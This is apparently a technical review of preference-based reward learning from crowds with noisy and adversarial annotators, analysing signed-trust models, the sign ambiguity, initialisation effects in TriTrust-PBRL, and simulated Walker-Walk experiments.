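Bonald and Combes prove that the optimal weight for an annotator's vote is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right, so multiplying by reliability is not quite optimal. The weight is 1.39 for an annotator who is right 80% of the time, 0 for one who guesses at random and −1.39 for one who is right 20% of the time. For the trainers who had one annotator with 95% accuracy and hired two more with 60%, the weights are 2.94 for the first and 0.41 for each of the others. The first annotator therefore always outvotes the other two, and accuracy stays at 95%, whereas an equal vote would have lowered it to 82%.

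### Reliability from agreement

Trainers seldom know these reliabilities in advance, but they can see how often annotators agree. Give two annotators +1 for each pair on which they agree and −1 for each on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average of these scores, C₁₂, equals the product of their reliabilities, ρ₁ × ρ₂. With a third annotator there are three such products, and Bonald and Combes combine them to isolate one reliability:

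ρ₁² = (C₁₂ × C₁₃) / C₂₃

Suppose the reliabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6. The first two annotators agree on 68% of pairs, so C₁₂ is 0.36. Each agrees with the third on only 32%, so C₁₃ and C₂₃ are both −0.36. The formula gives ρ₁² = 0.36, and the same calculation for the others shows that each reliability is either 0.6 or −0.6. Because C₁₃ and C₂₃ are negative, the third reliability must have the opposite sign from the first two. But reliabilities of −0.6, −0.6 and 0.6 would give the same agreement rates, since reversing both signs in a product leaves it unchanged.

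This method depends heavily on annotators making errors independently. Two contractors who copy their answers from the same chatbot agree almost every time, so the formula would give them high reliability scores even if the chatbot is wrong.

### The sign ambiguity

The fitted models have the same problem. If we reverse every score difference together with every annotator's trust, or replace c with 1 − c, then

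σ((−t) × (−d)) = σ(t × d)

(1 − c) × σ(−d) + c × σ(d) = c × σ(d) + (1 − c) × σ(−d)

A solution in which the fast gait is better and three of four annotators are reliable gives every label the same probability as one in which the slow gait is better and three of four are adversarial. Both solutions therefore fit any possible dataset equally well.

More data usually helps to decide between two explanations because some labels are more probable under one than under the other. Here every label is equally probable under both, so if the trainers initially thought the first explanation was nine times as likely as the second, they should still think so after a million comparisons. Hiring more annotators doesn't help either, because anyone who is reliable under one explanation is adversarial under the other. To decide, the trainers need information from outside the crowd's labels, such as a few comparisons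 from a source already known to be reliable.

Other changes that leave the predictions the same are harmless. The trainers can add ten points to every score, or double every score and halve every trust value, without changing the order of the behaviours. A change of sign, however, reverses the whole ranking, as Jin and colleagues note. A policy trained on the reversed scores would learn the worst behaviour it could find.

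Pooling avoids the ambiguity by setting every annotator's trust to +1, which assumes that the labels are right on balance. *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers* (Nordio, Tarable and Leonardi, 2023) lets reliability vary between workers but requires it to be positive, which excludes the reversed solution. The method therefore can't recognise an adversarial annotator.

Whitehill and colleagues make a weaker assumption. GLAD's prior for each annotator's trust is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Under this prior, a trust of t is e^(2t) times as probable as a trust of −t, so the odds between a solution and its reverse are e^(2T), where T is the sum of all the trusts. For three annotators with a trust of 1.39 and one with −1.39, the prior favours the correct solution by 256 to 1. More labels don't change these odds, because they come entirely from the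 prior. If three of the four annotators were adversarial, the prior would favour the wrong solution by the same odds.

### Average reliability or a headcount

Bonald and Combes give two conditions under which the labels determine everyone's reliability: at least three annotators must have nonzero reliability, and the average reliability must be positive.

The trainers need three informative annotators to find the size of each reliability. With two, they can observe only the product of the two reliabilities. If that product is 0.36, both reliabilities could be 0.6, or one could be 0.9 and the other 0.4.

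The positive average is needed for the sign. For each annotator, the method adds the squared reliability to the agreement scores with everyone else:

ρ₁² + C₁₂ + C₁₃ + … = ρ₁ × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

If the sum in brackets is positive, the total has the same sign as ρ₁. In effect, the method treats annotators as reliable if they agree on balance with the crowd, whose more informative members get more weight. Everyone answers equally often in this model, so the average over annotators is also the average over labels.

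This differs from requiring a reliable majority:

| Reliabilities | Reliable majority? | Average | Solution chosen by assuming a positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 | Yes | 0.3 | Correct |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | Yes | −0.15 | Reversed |
| 0.9, 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | No | 0.3 | Correct |
| 0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | No | −0.3 | Reversed |

In the second crowd, the method would mistake the adversarial annotator for an expert who is right 95% of the time, and would reverse the labels of the three honest annotators. A rule that picks the solution in which reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones would give the right answer for this crowd and the wrong one for the third. Trainers can't tell from the labels which rule suits a particular crowd, so they have to know something about the people they hired. Counting reliable and adversarial annotators is also difficult in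 practice, because the result can depend on annotators whose accuracy is close to chance, and it takes many labels to distinguish a reliability of 0.1 from −0.1.

Whether the average reliability is positive can depend on the scale used. Suppose two annotators are right 75% of the time and a third is right 5% of the time. Their reliabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9, which add up to 0.1, so the method of Bonald and Combes would choose the correct solution. GLAD's prior instead adds up trusts, which are log-odds when every item has an easiness of 1. These are about 1.1, 1.1 and −2.9, which add up to −0.7, so the prior would favour the reversed solution.

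A small positive average m makes the sign hard to find. Bonald and Combes prove that, for n annotators and a given quality among the best of them, the number of tasks needed to find the sign grows at least in proportion to 1/(n m²). In their hard case, two strong annotators on each side cancel out, and the many others are barely better than chance. Which pair of experts is right can then be inferred only from the weak annotators' slight lean toward the correct answer.

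This is the same inverse-square law as for pooled votes, but it matters much less here. A pooled vote has to overcome a small m separately on each pair, whereas a method that estimates reliability has to determine the direction only once for the whole dataset, using evidence from every pair that several annotators have labelled. With enough pairs, such a method can make good use of a crowd whose pooled labels are almost worthless, provided that the average really is positive.

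### When annotators label different pairs

Agreement rates are available only if annotators label the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues ask what a fitted reward model can determine more generally, assuming that everyone follows the signed-trust formula. Their identifiability theorem has two conditions:

- **Connected behaviours.** Draw a line between two behaviours whenever someone with nonzero trust has compared them. It must be possible to get from any behaviour to any other along these lines.
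- **Connected annotators.** Draw a line between two annotators with nonzero trust whenever both have labelled the same pair and its two behaviours have different scores. It must be possible to get from any such annotator to any other.

If both hold, any two solutions that predict the same label probabilities are related by

new score = a × old score + b

new trust = old trust / a

for some constants a and b, where a is not zero. Hosseini and colleagues also rescale the trusts so that the largest is 1 or −1. Then a can only be 1 or −1, and nothing is left undetermined except the sign and the harmless constant b.

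If nobody has compared the behaviours in one group with those in another, the labels don't show how the two groups rank against each other. The trainers can raise every score in one group by the same amount, and the scores will still predict the labels equally well.

Unconnected annotators create a different problem. Suppose one annotator compares only A with B and another compares only B with C. The comparisons connect all three behaviours, but the trainers could reverse their trust in the second annotator and the order of B and C without changing their trust in the first or the order of A and B. Each annotator's sign can therefore be reversed separately, instead of only the whole crowd's together. With ten annotators in such a chain, 1,024 solutions would fit the data equally well.

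Annotators don't always need to compare the same pairs. If the first annotator compares A with B and B with C, and the second compares A with C, the first annotator's labels determine the gap between A and C relative to the other gaps. As long as that gap isn't zero, we can use it to tell whether the second annotator agrees with the first. Some datasets that fail the theorem's sufficient conditions can therefore still be resolved up to a single sign.

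This matters for the claim under examination because the theorem doesn't cover the control tasks in which Hosseini and colleagues gave each simulated annotator pairs that no one else labelled. The shared reward network connects the annotators in those tasks, because fitting one person's comparisons also changes the scores of clips that only other people labelled. This makes it harder to reverse one annotator's part of the ranking independently. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as "an optimization mechanism, not an identifiability result". How well it works depends on how similar the clips are and how the network generalises between them.

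The theorem also assumes that the trainers know the label probabilities exactly, as they would with unlimited data. It doesn't establish how many comparisons are enough, or whether training will reach one of the two remaining solutions.

### How much it helps in practice

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each smile showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the reference labels. A majority vote matched the experts on 72% of the photographs and GLAD on 78%. When the researchers added up to 750 simulated adversarial labels, the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply, while GLAD reversed those labels and stayed much more accurate.

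For comparisons, the benefit of estimating reliability depends on how much the annotators differ. Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators ranking 20 items, with about 300 comparisons each. When three had a trust of 10 and six had a trust of 0.25, ordinary Bradley–Terry put 94% of item pairs in the right order, and the heterogeneous version, which estimates each annotator's reliability, put 98% in the right order. When all nine had a trust of 2.5, both got about 97%. Estimating reliability can also make the ranking slightly worse. With about 76 comparisons each and trusts of 2.5 and 1, the heterogeneous version did no better than the ordinary one, because it had extra parameters to estimate and they could improve the ranking only a little.

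Shejole and colleagues simulated a much more difficult crowd of 500 workers, with competencies drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and had them compare 100 items. From 2,000 comparisons to 100,000, pooled methods did poorly, while methods that estimated each worker's competency did well. Pooling failed because competencies above and below zero almost cancel out. With 500 draws, the average is typically about 0.026 above or below zero. Even if it is positive, pooling needs about 1,500 times as many comparisons to separate items with close scores as it would with an ideal crowd. But the average squared competency is one-third, so the individual labels still contain plenty of information.

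In a version without adversarial workers, where competencies ranged from 0 to 1, the pooled methods did better with the fewest comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, each worker gave only four, too few to estimate competency well. When comparisons were plentiful, the methods that estimated competency did better.

They also used 250,249 real judgments from 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. The dataset's collectors had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps. On the remaining data, ordinary Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and the researchers' own signed-trust method 79.2%, so estimating reliability made almost no difference. The gain was larger on a smaller set of reading-difficulty comparisons, where ordinary Bradley–Terry got 68.0%, signed trust 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%. Neither way of modelling annotators was better on both datasets.

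The researchers then added simulated spammers to the face data until they made up 44.4% of all workers. In separate conditions, the spammers chose at random, always favoured one side, or gave reversed answers, and a final condition mixed the three types equally. Each spammer gave as many comparisons as a typical real worker. As the share of spammers grew, the pooled methods became much less accurate, while the signed-trust methods lost the least accuracy.

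The real workers were the majority in every condition, but that doesn't guarantee a positive average. If malicious workers made up 44.4% of the total and were always wrong, the average would be positive only if the real workers were right more than 90% of the time. In the mixed condition, 63% would be enough.

It is unclear how Shejole and colleagues' method found the right direction in the most difficult cases. Its normalisation fixes the average and scale of the scores, but not their sign. The method starts with every score at zero and every worker's competency at 0.8. Fitting the scores with equal competencies is the same as pooling the labels, so this starting point should lead to the direction that the average label supports. That would work for the face data as long as the workers' average competency stayed positive. But when competencies are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, their average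 is negative half the time, and the method should then return a reversed ranking.

In another puzzling test on the face data, Shejole and colleagues report that starting every worker at a given competency or at its negative led to identical performance, which they attribute to the formula's symmetry. But that symmetry should produce opposite rankings, one with 79% of pairs in the right order and the other with 21%. Equal scores require an extra step that chooses the direction, and the paper doesn't describe one. The scoring code may have flipped any reversed ranking before measuring it. Another possibility, for the simulation with 500 workers, is that all ten repetitions used the same crowd and its average competency happened to be positive. The results are good evidence that comparisons can separate reliable workers from adversarial ones even when the two groups nearly cancel out, but not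 that comparisons can show which group is which.

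## How training chooses between the reward and its reverse

Two opposite rankings can fit the same comparisons equally well, and which one a training run ends with depends on where it starts and on its first few updates. TriTrust-PBRL (preference-based reinforcement learning), the method Hosseini and colleagues propose in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, is a clear example. It learns the signed trusts and the shared reward model together by gradient descent, and it doesn't change how the policy learns from that reward.

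In the January 2026 version, the reward model started from random values and a single loss trained both the reward and the trusts. The current version changes both the starting values and the loss. It cites the August 2026 paper by Shejole and colleagues, so it dates from that month or later.

### What moves an annotator's trust

Under signed trust, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(t × d), where d is the score gap. For each comparison, the gradient of the penalty with respect to trust is

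(σ(t × d) − y) × d

where y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The bracket is the error in the prediction. Gradient descent moves trust against the gradient, so a negative value raises trust and a positive value lowers it.

Suppose the reward model scores A 0.4 higher than B and the annotator's trust is 1. The predicted chance that the annotator picks A is then 60%. If the annotator picks A, the gradient is (0.60 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.16, and trust rises. If the annotator picks B, the gradient is 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24, and trust falls by more, because B was the less likely label.

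Over many such pairs, the average push depends on how often the annotator agrees with the reward model. In the next table, A really is the better clip, and a positive number means that trust rises:

| Current trust | Reliable (73% right) | Noisy (50% right) | Adversarial (27% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| 0 | +0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| −1 | +0.13 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

The reliable annotator's trust rises from all three starting values, and the adversarial annotator's falls. The noisy annotator's trust moves back towards zero from either side. Hosseini and colleagues prove this last point for any spread of score gaps, as long as some gaps aren't zero. But the proof covers only the average update with the reward held fixed. In training, each update uses a small random batch of labels and can overshoot, and the reward keeps changing.

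The table also assumes that the reward model ranks the pair correctly. If it scored A lower by 0.4 instead, the reliable and adversarial columns would swap. So the updates measure annotators' agreement with the reward model's current ranking, and they can sort annotators correctly only if that ranking is already roughly right.

### Scaling the trusts and splitting the loss

Every annotator starts with a raw trust of 0.01. Using these values directly would make the updates to the reward model about a hundred times weaker than in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The raw values could also grow without limit later in training. The method therefore passes each one through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then divides by the largest absolute value among the annotators, so that at least one always has a trust of 1 or −1.

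It also gives each annotator a weight, equal to the size of their bounded trust divided by the average size. Here is how this works for four annotators partway through training:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trust | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| After tanh | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.10 | −0.76 |
| After dividing by the largest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.11 | −0.84 |
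| Weight | 1.39 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 1.17 |

When two clips have nearly equal scores, a label's influence on the reward model is proportional to the annotator's weight times their normalised trust. This product is about 1% as large for annotator 3 as for annotator 1, so a noisy annotator has almost no influence. Annotator 4 has about 70% as much influence as annotator 1, but in the opposite direction.

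The current version updates reward and trust with separate losses. The reward loss includes the weights but treats them as fixed, and the trust loss treats the score gaps as fixed. If the trust loss also included the weights, training could lower it by moving weight away from annotators whose labels are hard to predict, without improving any predictions.

Scaling the trusts also changes how fast they move. It multiplies the trust gradient by

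(1 − tanh²(t)) / (largest bounded trust)

where t is now the raw trust. This factor is always positive, so it can't reverse an update, but its size varies enormously. At the starting value of 0.01 it is about 100. For an annotator whose raw trust has reached 2, the highest in the group, it is about 0.07. The same prediction error therefore moves trust more than a thousand times as far at the start as it does later, and an early mistake about direction is hard to undo.

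### The first step as an equal vote

In the current version, the reward model initially scores every clip zero, so the gap d is zero on every pair. The trust gradient has d as a factor, so no trust changes in the first step. All the raw trusts are still 0.01, which normalises to 1, and all the weights are 1. The reward model therefore takes its first step as if the labels were pooled, with each label pulling the gap by the same amount towards the clip the annotator chose.

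Suppose four annotators label 100 pairs each, and the reliable, noisy and adversarial ones are right 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. The first vote then comes out as follows:

| Mixture | Labels for the better clip | Labels for the worse clip |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one noisy | 269 | 131 |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 246 | 154 |
| Two reliable, two adversarial | 200 | 200 |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 154 | 246 |

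With three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, the reward model begins to favor the right ranking. The reliable annotators then agree with it more often than not, so their trust stays positive, while the adversarial annotator's trust falls below zero. From then on, the method reverses that annotator's labels, which raises the share of labels supporting the right ranking from 61.5% to 73% and doubles the average reliability from 0.23 to 0.46.

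With one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones, the same steps lead to the opposite result. The reward model starts to learn the reversed ranking, the adversarial annotators' labels agree with it, and the method reverses the reliable annotator's labels. At the end, 73% of the labels fit the reversed ranking. Trainers who checked the learned trust values would see three positive and one negative, as in the successful run.

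Other methods with signed trust also depend on their starting point. Jin and colleagues start every score and every trust at 1, so their first step also weights all annotators equally. They acknowledge that this implicitly assumes "the majority of the users are trustworthy". In their simulations with adversarial annotators, these made up one-third of the crowd, so the assumption always held. The alternative is to use outside information to choose the starting trusts. Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as needing a gold-standard dataset to do this, although it usually starts by treating every annotator as perfect, which requires no such data.

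As with any pooled vote, more comparisons make the result of this first step more predictable, whether it is right or wrong.

### Tests with simulated annotators

Hosseini and colleagues used simulated data, with no robot and no policy, to test whether training finds the reward or its reverse. Each clip has 50 steps, and its score is the sum over those steps of tanh(θ · s), where s describes the situation at that step and θ is the set of numbers learned in training. If θ is zero, every clip scores zero. Changing the sign of θ exactly reverses the ranking, so the model itself isn't biased toward either one.

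A reliable simulated annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the true scores, so it often makes mistakes on close pairs and is right only about 73% of the time overall. An adversarial one follows the same formula with the scores reversed.

The researchers ran each mixture 200 times with the same amount of data. They counted a run as correct if the learned scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. For comparison, they also started the reward model from large random values:

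| Mixture | Correct from a zero start | Correct from a large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one noisy | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

When training started from zero, it always learned the direction favored by the larger group, whether reliable or adversarial. A larger experiment covered all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into reliable, noisy and adversarial, with 100 runs for each. Reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones in 30 of these mixtures, are outnumbered by them in 30, and tie with them in six. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs where reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. It did about as well as chance when the two groups tied, and learned the reversed reward when adversarial annotators outnumbered reliable ones.

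The result at a tie makes sense if the first vote decides the outcome. The labels favor neither the reward nor its reverse overall, so a small accidental imbalance moves the reward model slightly toward one of them. The trust updates then strengthen this tendency until it is firm, because they cannot distinguish an accidental imbalance from a real one.

These results also support counting only reliable and adversarial annotators, not noisy ones. One of the 30 favourable mixtures has only one reliable annotator and nine noisy ones. About 1% of the 3,000 runs in this group failed, which is about 30 runs. Even if all of those failures came from this mixture, it would still have succeeded about 70% of the time.

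### How large the starting scores can be

A reward network normally starts with small random scores, somewhere between the two conditions in the first table. Hosseini and colleagues therefore varied the starting scale, which they measure as the typical gap between two clips' scores before training (the root mean square, to be exact). These are the percentages of correct runs, again out of 200:

| Mixture | Gap 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6 |
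|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one noisy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 34.5 | 16 |
| Two reliable, one adversarial, one noisy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 60.5 | 81.5 |

The large random start in the earlier comparison corresponds to a gap of 1.4. The results here differ slightly because the runs used different random numbers.

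Up to a gap of 0.5, the larger side still nearly always wins, and the first failures appear where its lead is smallest. At 0.5, the mixture with two reliable annotators, one adversarial and one noisy succeeds 92% of the time, while three reliable annotators and a noisy one still succeed every time. We would expect this if the annotators' combined vote has to overcome the random ranking that the reward model starts with.

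According to Hosseini and colleagues, a standard network scoring 50-step clips starts with a gap of roughly 0.25 to 0.5. The method works with gaps of that size but fails badly at 1.4, and they tested nothing between 0.5 and 1.4.

Longer clips could push a network into the untested range, because a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores. If each step contributed independently, going from 50 steps to 200 would double the typical gap, from 0.5 to 1.0. The researchers varied clip length from 10 steps to 200, and the zero start gave the right direction in every run when reliable annotators were ahead. But they reset the scale of the random start at each length and reduced the learning rate for longer clips. The test therefore shows that length alone does no harm, but it doesn't show what happens when trainers lengthen the clips and change nothing else.

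### Why a large random start does worse than chance

With three reliable annotators and one noisy one, only 36 of 200 runs (18%) were correct. If the random start made either direction equally likely, about 100 would have been correct, and the shortfall is about nine standard deviations. Something must be pushing these runs towards the wrong answer, even though none of the annotators is adversarial.

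A run can also fail the correlation test by learning nothing clear in either direction, but the other two mixtures suggest that this was rare. Swapping reliable and adversarial annotators amounts to reversing the true reward, so a run that learns the reverse from three reliable annotators and one adversarial corresponds to a run that learns the truth from one reliable annotator and three adversarial. The success rates for these two mixtures, 36% and 62.5%, add up to 98.5%, so few runs can have learned neither the reward nor its reverse. Most of the failed runs with three reliable annotators must therefore have learned the reverse.

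The formula for the trust update suggests an explanation that Hosseini and colleagues don't give. With a score gap of 1.4 and a normalised trust of 1, the model predicts an 80% chance that the annotator will choose the higher-scoring clip. But the starting scores are random, so annotators of every type agree with them only about half the time. The predictions are therefore too confident on average, and the update corrects for this by lowering everyone's trust.

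This correction is 1.4 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.42, and the scaling factor multiplies it by 100. With a learning rate of 0.001, for example, the first step would take each annotator's raw trust from 0.01 to about −0.03. The update was meant to bring trust closer to zero, but it overshoots and makes every trust negative. Training then reverses every label, so the reward model learns the opposite of what the crowd reported.

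A smaller starting gap, such as 0.5, avoids the problem. The correction is then 0.5 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.06, and the same learning rate would leave trust at about 0.004, which is still positive. An abrupt change in outcome at some gap between 0.5 and 1.4 is therefore plausible, though the exact point would depend on the learning rate.

The explanation also fits the results at the largest scales. A stronger reliable majority makes the result worse, as expected if the method learns the reverse of what the labels indicate. At a gap of 6, three reliable annotators and one noisy one never produce the right direction, while two reliable annotators, one adversarial and one noisy produce it 28.5% of the time. The crowd with three adversarial annotators does best, at 81.5%, because most of its labels are wrong.

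A simple test would be to start the raw trusts at 0.5 instead of 0.01. The scaling factor would then be about 1.7 rather than 100, so the first step could hardly overshoot. If success rates from a large random start rose to around one half or higher, the overshoot probably caused the rest of the failures.

Trainers can avoid this problem by starting the reward at zero. Still, the random-start results qualify any claim about reliable majorities. The same annotators, giving the same kind of labels, led to the right reward in all the runs or in fewer than one in five, depending on a setting unrelated to the quality of the feedback. The 62.5% success rate with three adversarial annotators seems to come from the same fault, so it does not show an advantage of random starts.

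### Weaker and part-time adversaries

An adversarial annotator may be less thorough than those in these mixtures. Hosseini and colleagues kept three reliable annotators, started the reward at zero, and varied the fourth annotator in two ways.

In the first, the fourth annotator was consistently adversarial but less sensitive to differences between clips, with a true trust of −0.5 or −0.25 instead of −1. The learned trust became negative in each case, though closer to zero for the weaker adversaries, and reached its final level within the first few dozen of 400 training steps. The method therefore took no longer to detect a weak adversary than a strong one, but it made less use of the weak adversary's reversed labels.

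In the second, the fourth annotator flipped labels at random. When half were flipped, the learned trust settled at about zero, which is right because such labels are no better than guesses. When a quarter were flipped, the trust briefly dipped below zero and then settled at a slightly positive value. An adversarial annotator who is normally right 73% of the time and flips a quarter of the labels is still right about 61% of the time, and so is still more reliable than guessing.

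The brief dip below zero shows that a trust update can go wrong before the evidence corrects it. It did no lasting harm here, presumably because three other annotators kept the reward from reversing.

Random flipping suits a method that gives each annotator one trust value. If the same annotator instead reversed every label on one kind of clip and labeled the rest correctly, the labels would contain much more information than randomly flipped ones, but a single trust value could not represent the pattern. The method would average the two habits and might settle on a small positive trust, while the reversed labels still misled the reward model about that kind of clip. Hosseini and colleagues list trust that varies with the situation as future work.

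### Headcount or average reliability

Hosseini and colleagues say that reliable annotators must outnumber adversarial ones for training to succeed. Their experiments can't distinguish this condition from one that requires average reliability to be positive. In the mixtures of four and ten annotators, each adversarial annotator is wrong as often as a reliable one is right, so with equal workloads either both conditions hold or neither does. The tests with weaker adversaries don't separate the conditions either, because three reliable annotators and one weak adversary satisfy both.

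The method's first step suggests that the annotators' average reliability matters more than whether most of them are reliable, because it gives every label the same influence, whether the annotator is barely better than chance or almost always wrong. If everyone labels equally often, the earlier crowd with three annotators of reliability 0.1 and one of −0.9 should start the reward model in the wrong direction, despite its reliable majority, and the trust updates should then reinforce the error. With two annotators of reliability 0.9 and three of −0.1, the method should recover the true reward, although most of the crowd is adversarial.

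The number of comparisons each annotator labels should also matter, because the loss is a sum over comparisons, not annotators. If one adversarial annotator supplies most of the labels, the first training step can move the model towards the reversed reward even when most annotators are reliable.

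## What larger feedback budgets did in simulated control tasks

The claim that "quantity is not enough without quality" is based on an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to walk while comparisons were still being collected. Hosseini and colleagues reported the experiment in the January 2026 version of their paper and changed it for the current version, dated 30 November 2026.

The task, Walker-Walk, comes from DMControl, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. A two-legged figure has to stay upright and move forward. The task has its own reward, up to 1,000 per episode, which the learning system does not receive. The simulated annotators use this reward to label pairs of clips, and the researchers use it to score the final policy.

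Each experiment had five annotators. In the January version, the reliable, noisy and adversarial ones had reliabilities of about 1, 0 and −1. No two annotators labelled the same pair. The researchers tried ten mixtures with four feedback budgets and trained the policy with signed trust each time. These are the average final scores, rounded, with the average reliability that each mixture has if everyone labels equally often:

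| Reliable / noisy / adversarial | Average reliability | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 / 1 / 0 | 0.8 | 853 | 835 | 931 | 951 |
| 4 / 0 / 1 | 0.6 | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 / 2 / 0 | 0.6 | 454 | 544 | 872 | 949 |
| 3 / 1 / 1 | 0.4 | 210 | 377 | 921 | 944 |
| 2 / 3 / 0 | 0.4 | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 3 / 0 / 2 | 0.2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
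| 2 / 2 / 1 | 0.2 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 / 1 / 2 | 0 | 74 | 56 | 188 | 24 |
| 2 / 0 / 3 | −0.2 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

Extra comparisons helped little when all five annotators were reliable, because the policy had little room to improve. It scored 891 with 500 comparisons and only 52 points more with 10,000. With three reliable and two adversarial annotators, the same increase raised the score from 65 to 954. In the bottom row, where adversarial annotators outnumber reliable ones, the score fell with each increase in comparisons.

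The mixture with two reliable annotators, two noisy and one adversarial doesn't fit the claim. Its reliable annotators outnumber its adversarial one, but it ended at 66 after reaching 829 at 5,000 comparisons. Requiring more than half of the five annotators to be reliable would exclude this mixture, but it would also exclude the one with two reliable and three noisy annotators, which reached 942. Average reliability doesn't separate success from failure either, since the mixture that ended at 66 has the same average as the one that ended at 954.

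### What an adversarial annotator adds

The budget experiment has no pooled baseline, so a single row can't show whether signed trust helped or whether an ordinary fit would have improved just as much with more comparisons. Comparing rows gives some indirect evidence.

When each pair gets one label, two crowds with the same average reliability produce the same kind of data for a pooled fit, so they should score about the same if the learned trusts make no difference. The table has three sets of two mixtures with equal averages. At 5,000 comparisons, the mixture with more adversarial and fewer noisy annotators scored higher in each set: 948 against 872, 921 against 314, and 945 against 829. A method that reverses adversarial labels should produce this pattern, because it can learn from those labels but not from random ones.

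Replacing one noisy annotator with an adversarial one is a more direct test. The table contains four such replacements that leave the reliable annotators outnumbering the adversarial ones. All four lowered the score at 500 and 1,000 comparisons and raised it at 5,000. For example, in a crowd with four reliable members, changing the fifth from noisy to adversarial lowered the score from 853 to 660 at 500 comparisons and raised it from 931 to 948 at 5,000. The likely reason is that reversed labels mislead the reward model until the method learns to flip them, after which they are useful.

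One result in the current version doesn't follow this timing. With two reliable and two noisy annotators, adding an adversarial fifth annotator led to a score of 533 at only 500 comparisons, while adding a noisy fifth led to 263. In January, the order was reversed, with the same two mixtures scoring 197 and 381 at this budget.

If the five annotators share 500 comparisons equally, the crowd with the noisy fifth annotator supplies 200 informative labels and 300 coin flips. The crowd with the adversarial annotator supplies 300 informative labels if the method reverses that annotator's 100 labels early enough. The current method starts the reward at zero, while the January method started it at random values, so the current method may well detect the adversarial annotator sooner.

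Chance could also explain the difference. The current version has only five runs per combination, and at a small budget some runs may learn to walk while others fail completely. If individual scores typically differed from their average by 300 points, a gap of 270 between two averages of five would be about 1.4 standard errors. The result is compatible with adversarial labels being more useful than noise, but establishing how early that happens would take many more runs.

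### What changed between the versions

The January experiment had no budget between 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons. Results for several mixtures improved greatly between those two budgets, and Hosseini and colleagues suggested that around 5,000 comparisons were enough for the reliable feedback to dominate. The current version includes budgets from 500 to 5,000, and policies trained on favourable mixtures recover by 2,000 to 3,000. The apparent threshold at 5,000 was therefore at least partly a result of the widely spaced budgets.

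The largest feedback budget in the current version is half the largest in the January version, so the new results don't cover 10,000 comparisons, where the mixture of two reliable annotators, two noisy ones and one adversarial one had collapsed. They therefore don't show whether the revised method prevents that collapse.

The current version also limits its policy experiments to crowds where reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. The evidence that a policy stays bad when adversarial annotators are in the majority therefore comes from a single mixture in the January version, with two reliable annotators and three adversarial ones, plus one mixture with equal numbers of each. The synthetic tests cover many more unfavourable mixtures, but they measure the learned reward on fixed data and don't train a policy.

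### How an early error affects later comparisons

In interactive training, the learned reward influences which behaviour the annotators see next. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software stores the policy's behaviour in a buffer and draws pairs of clips from it for labelling.

Suppose the first labels leave the reward model favouring a low crouch over upright steps. The policy then crouches more often, so the buffer fills with crouches and many of the next pairs compare one crouch with another. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula is right 82% of the time when the true scores differ by 1.5, but only 52.5% of the time when they differ by 0.1. Reliability falls from 0.64 to 0.05, so by the inverse-square rule, deciding one of the new pairs takes about 160 times as many labels as deciding an old one.

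Even if an annotator always picks the better clip, learning which of two crouches is slightly better gives the reward model little information about how to walk.

Signed trust can make the error worse. If the reward model favours crouching, reliable annotators disagree with it, and the method may reverse their labels so that they support crouching too. The same reversal can happen on a fixed dataset, but the clips of good walking stay in the data, whereas in interactive training the policy may stop producing them.

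Shi and colleagues mention earlier work guaranteeing that a good policy can be learned from a fixed dataset even when some comparisons are corrupted. The guarantee assumes adequate coverage, which roughly means that the data include the behaviour a good policy needs. Interactive training has to collect such data as it goes, and an early error can prevent that.

Two features of the training system reduce the danger. Old clips remain in the buffer, so annotators don't see only the latest behaviour. The method also builds on the PEBBLE algorithm (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021). As Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) explain in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, PEBBLE trains the agent to explore a wide range of situations before collecting preferences. The first pairs are therefore more varied than clips from an untrained policy would be.

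### The collapse at 10,000 comparisons

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes explain why some mixtures improved with 5,000 comparisons but got worse with 10,000. The largest drop was from 829 to 66, in the mixture with two reliable annotators, two noisy and one adversarial.

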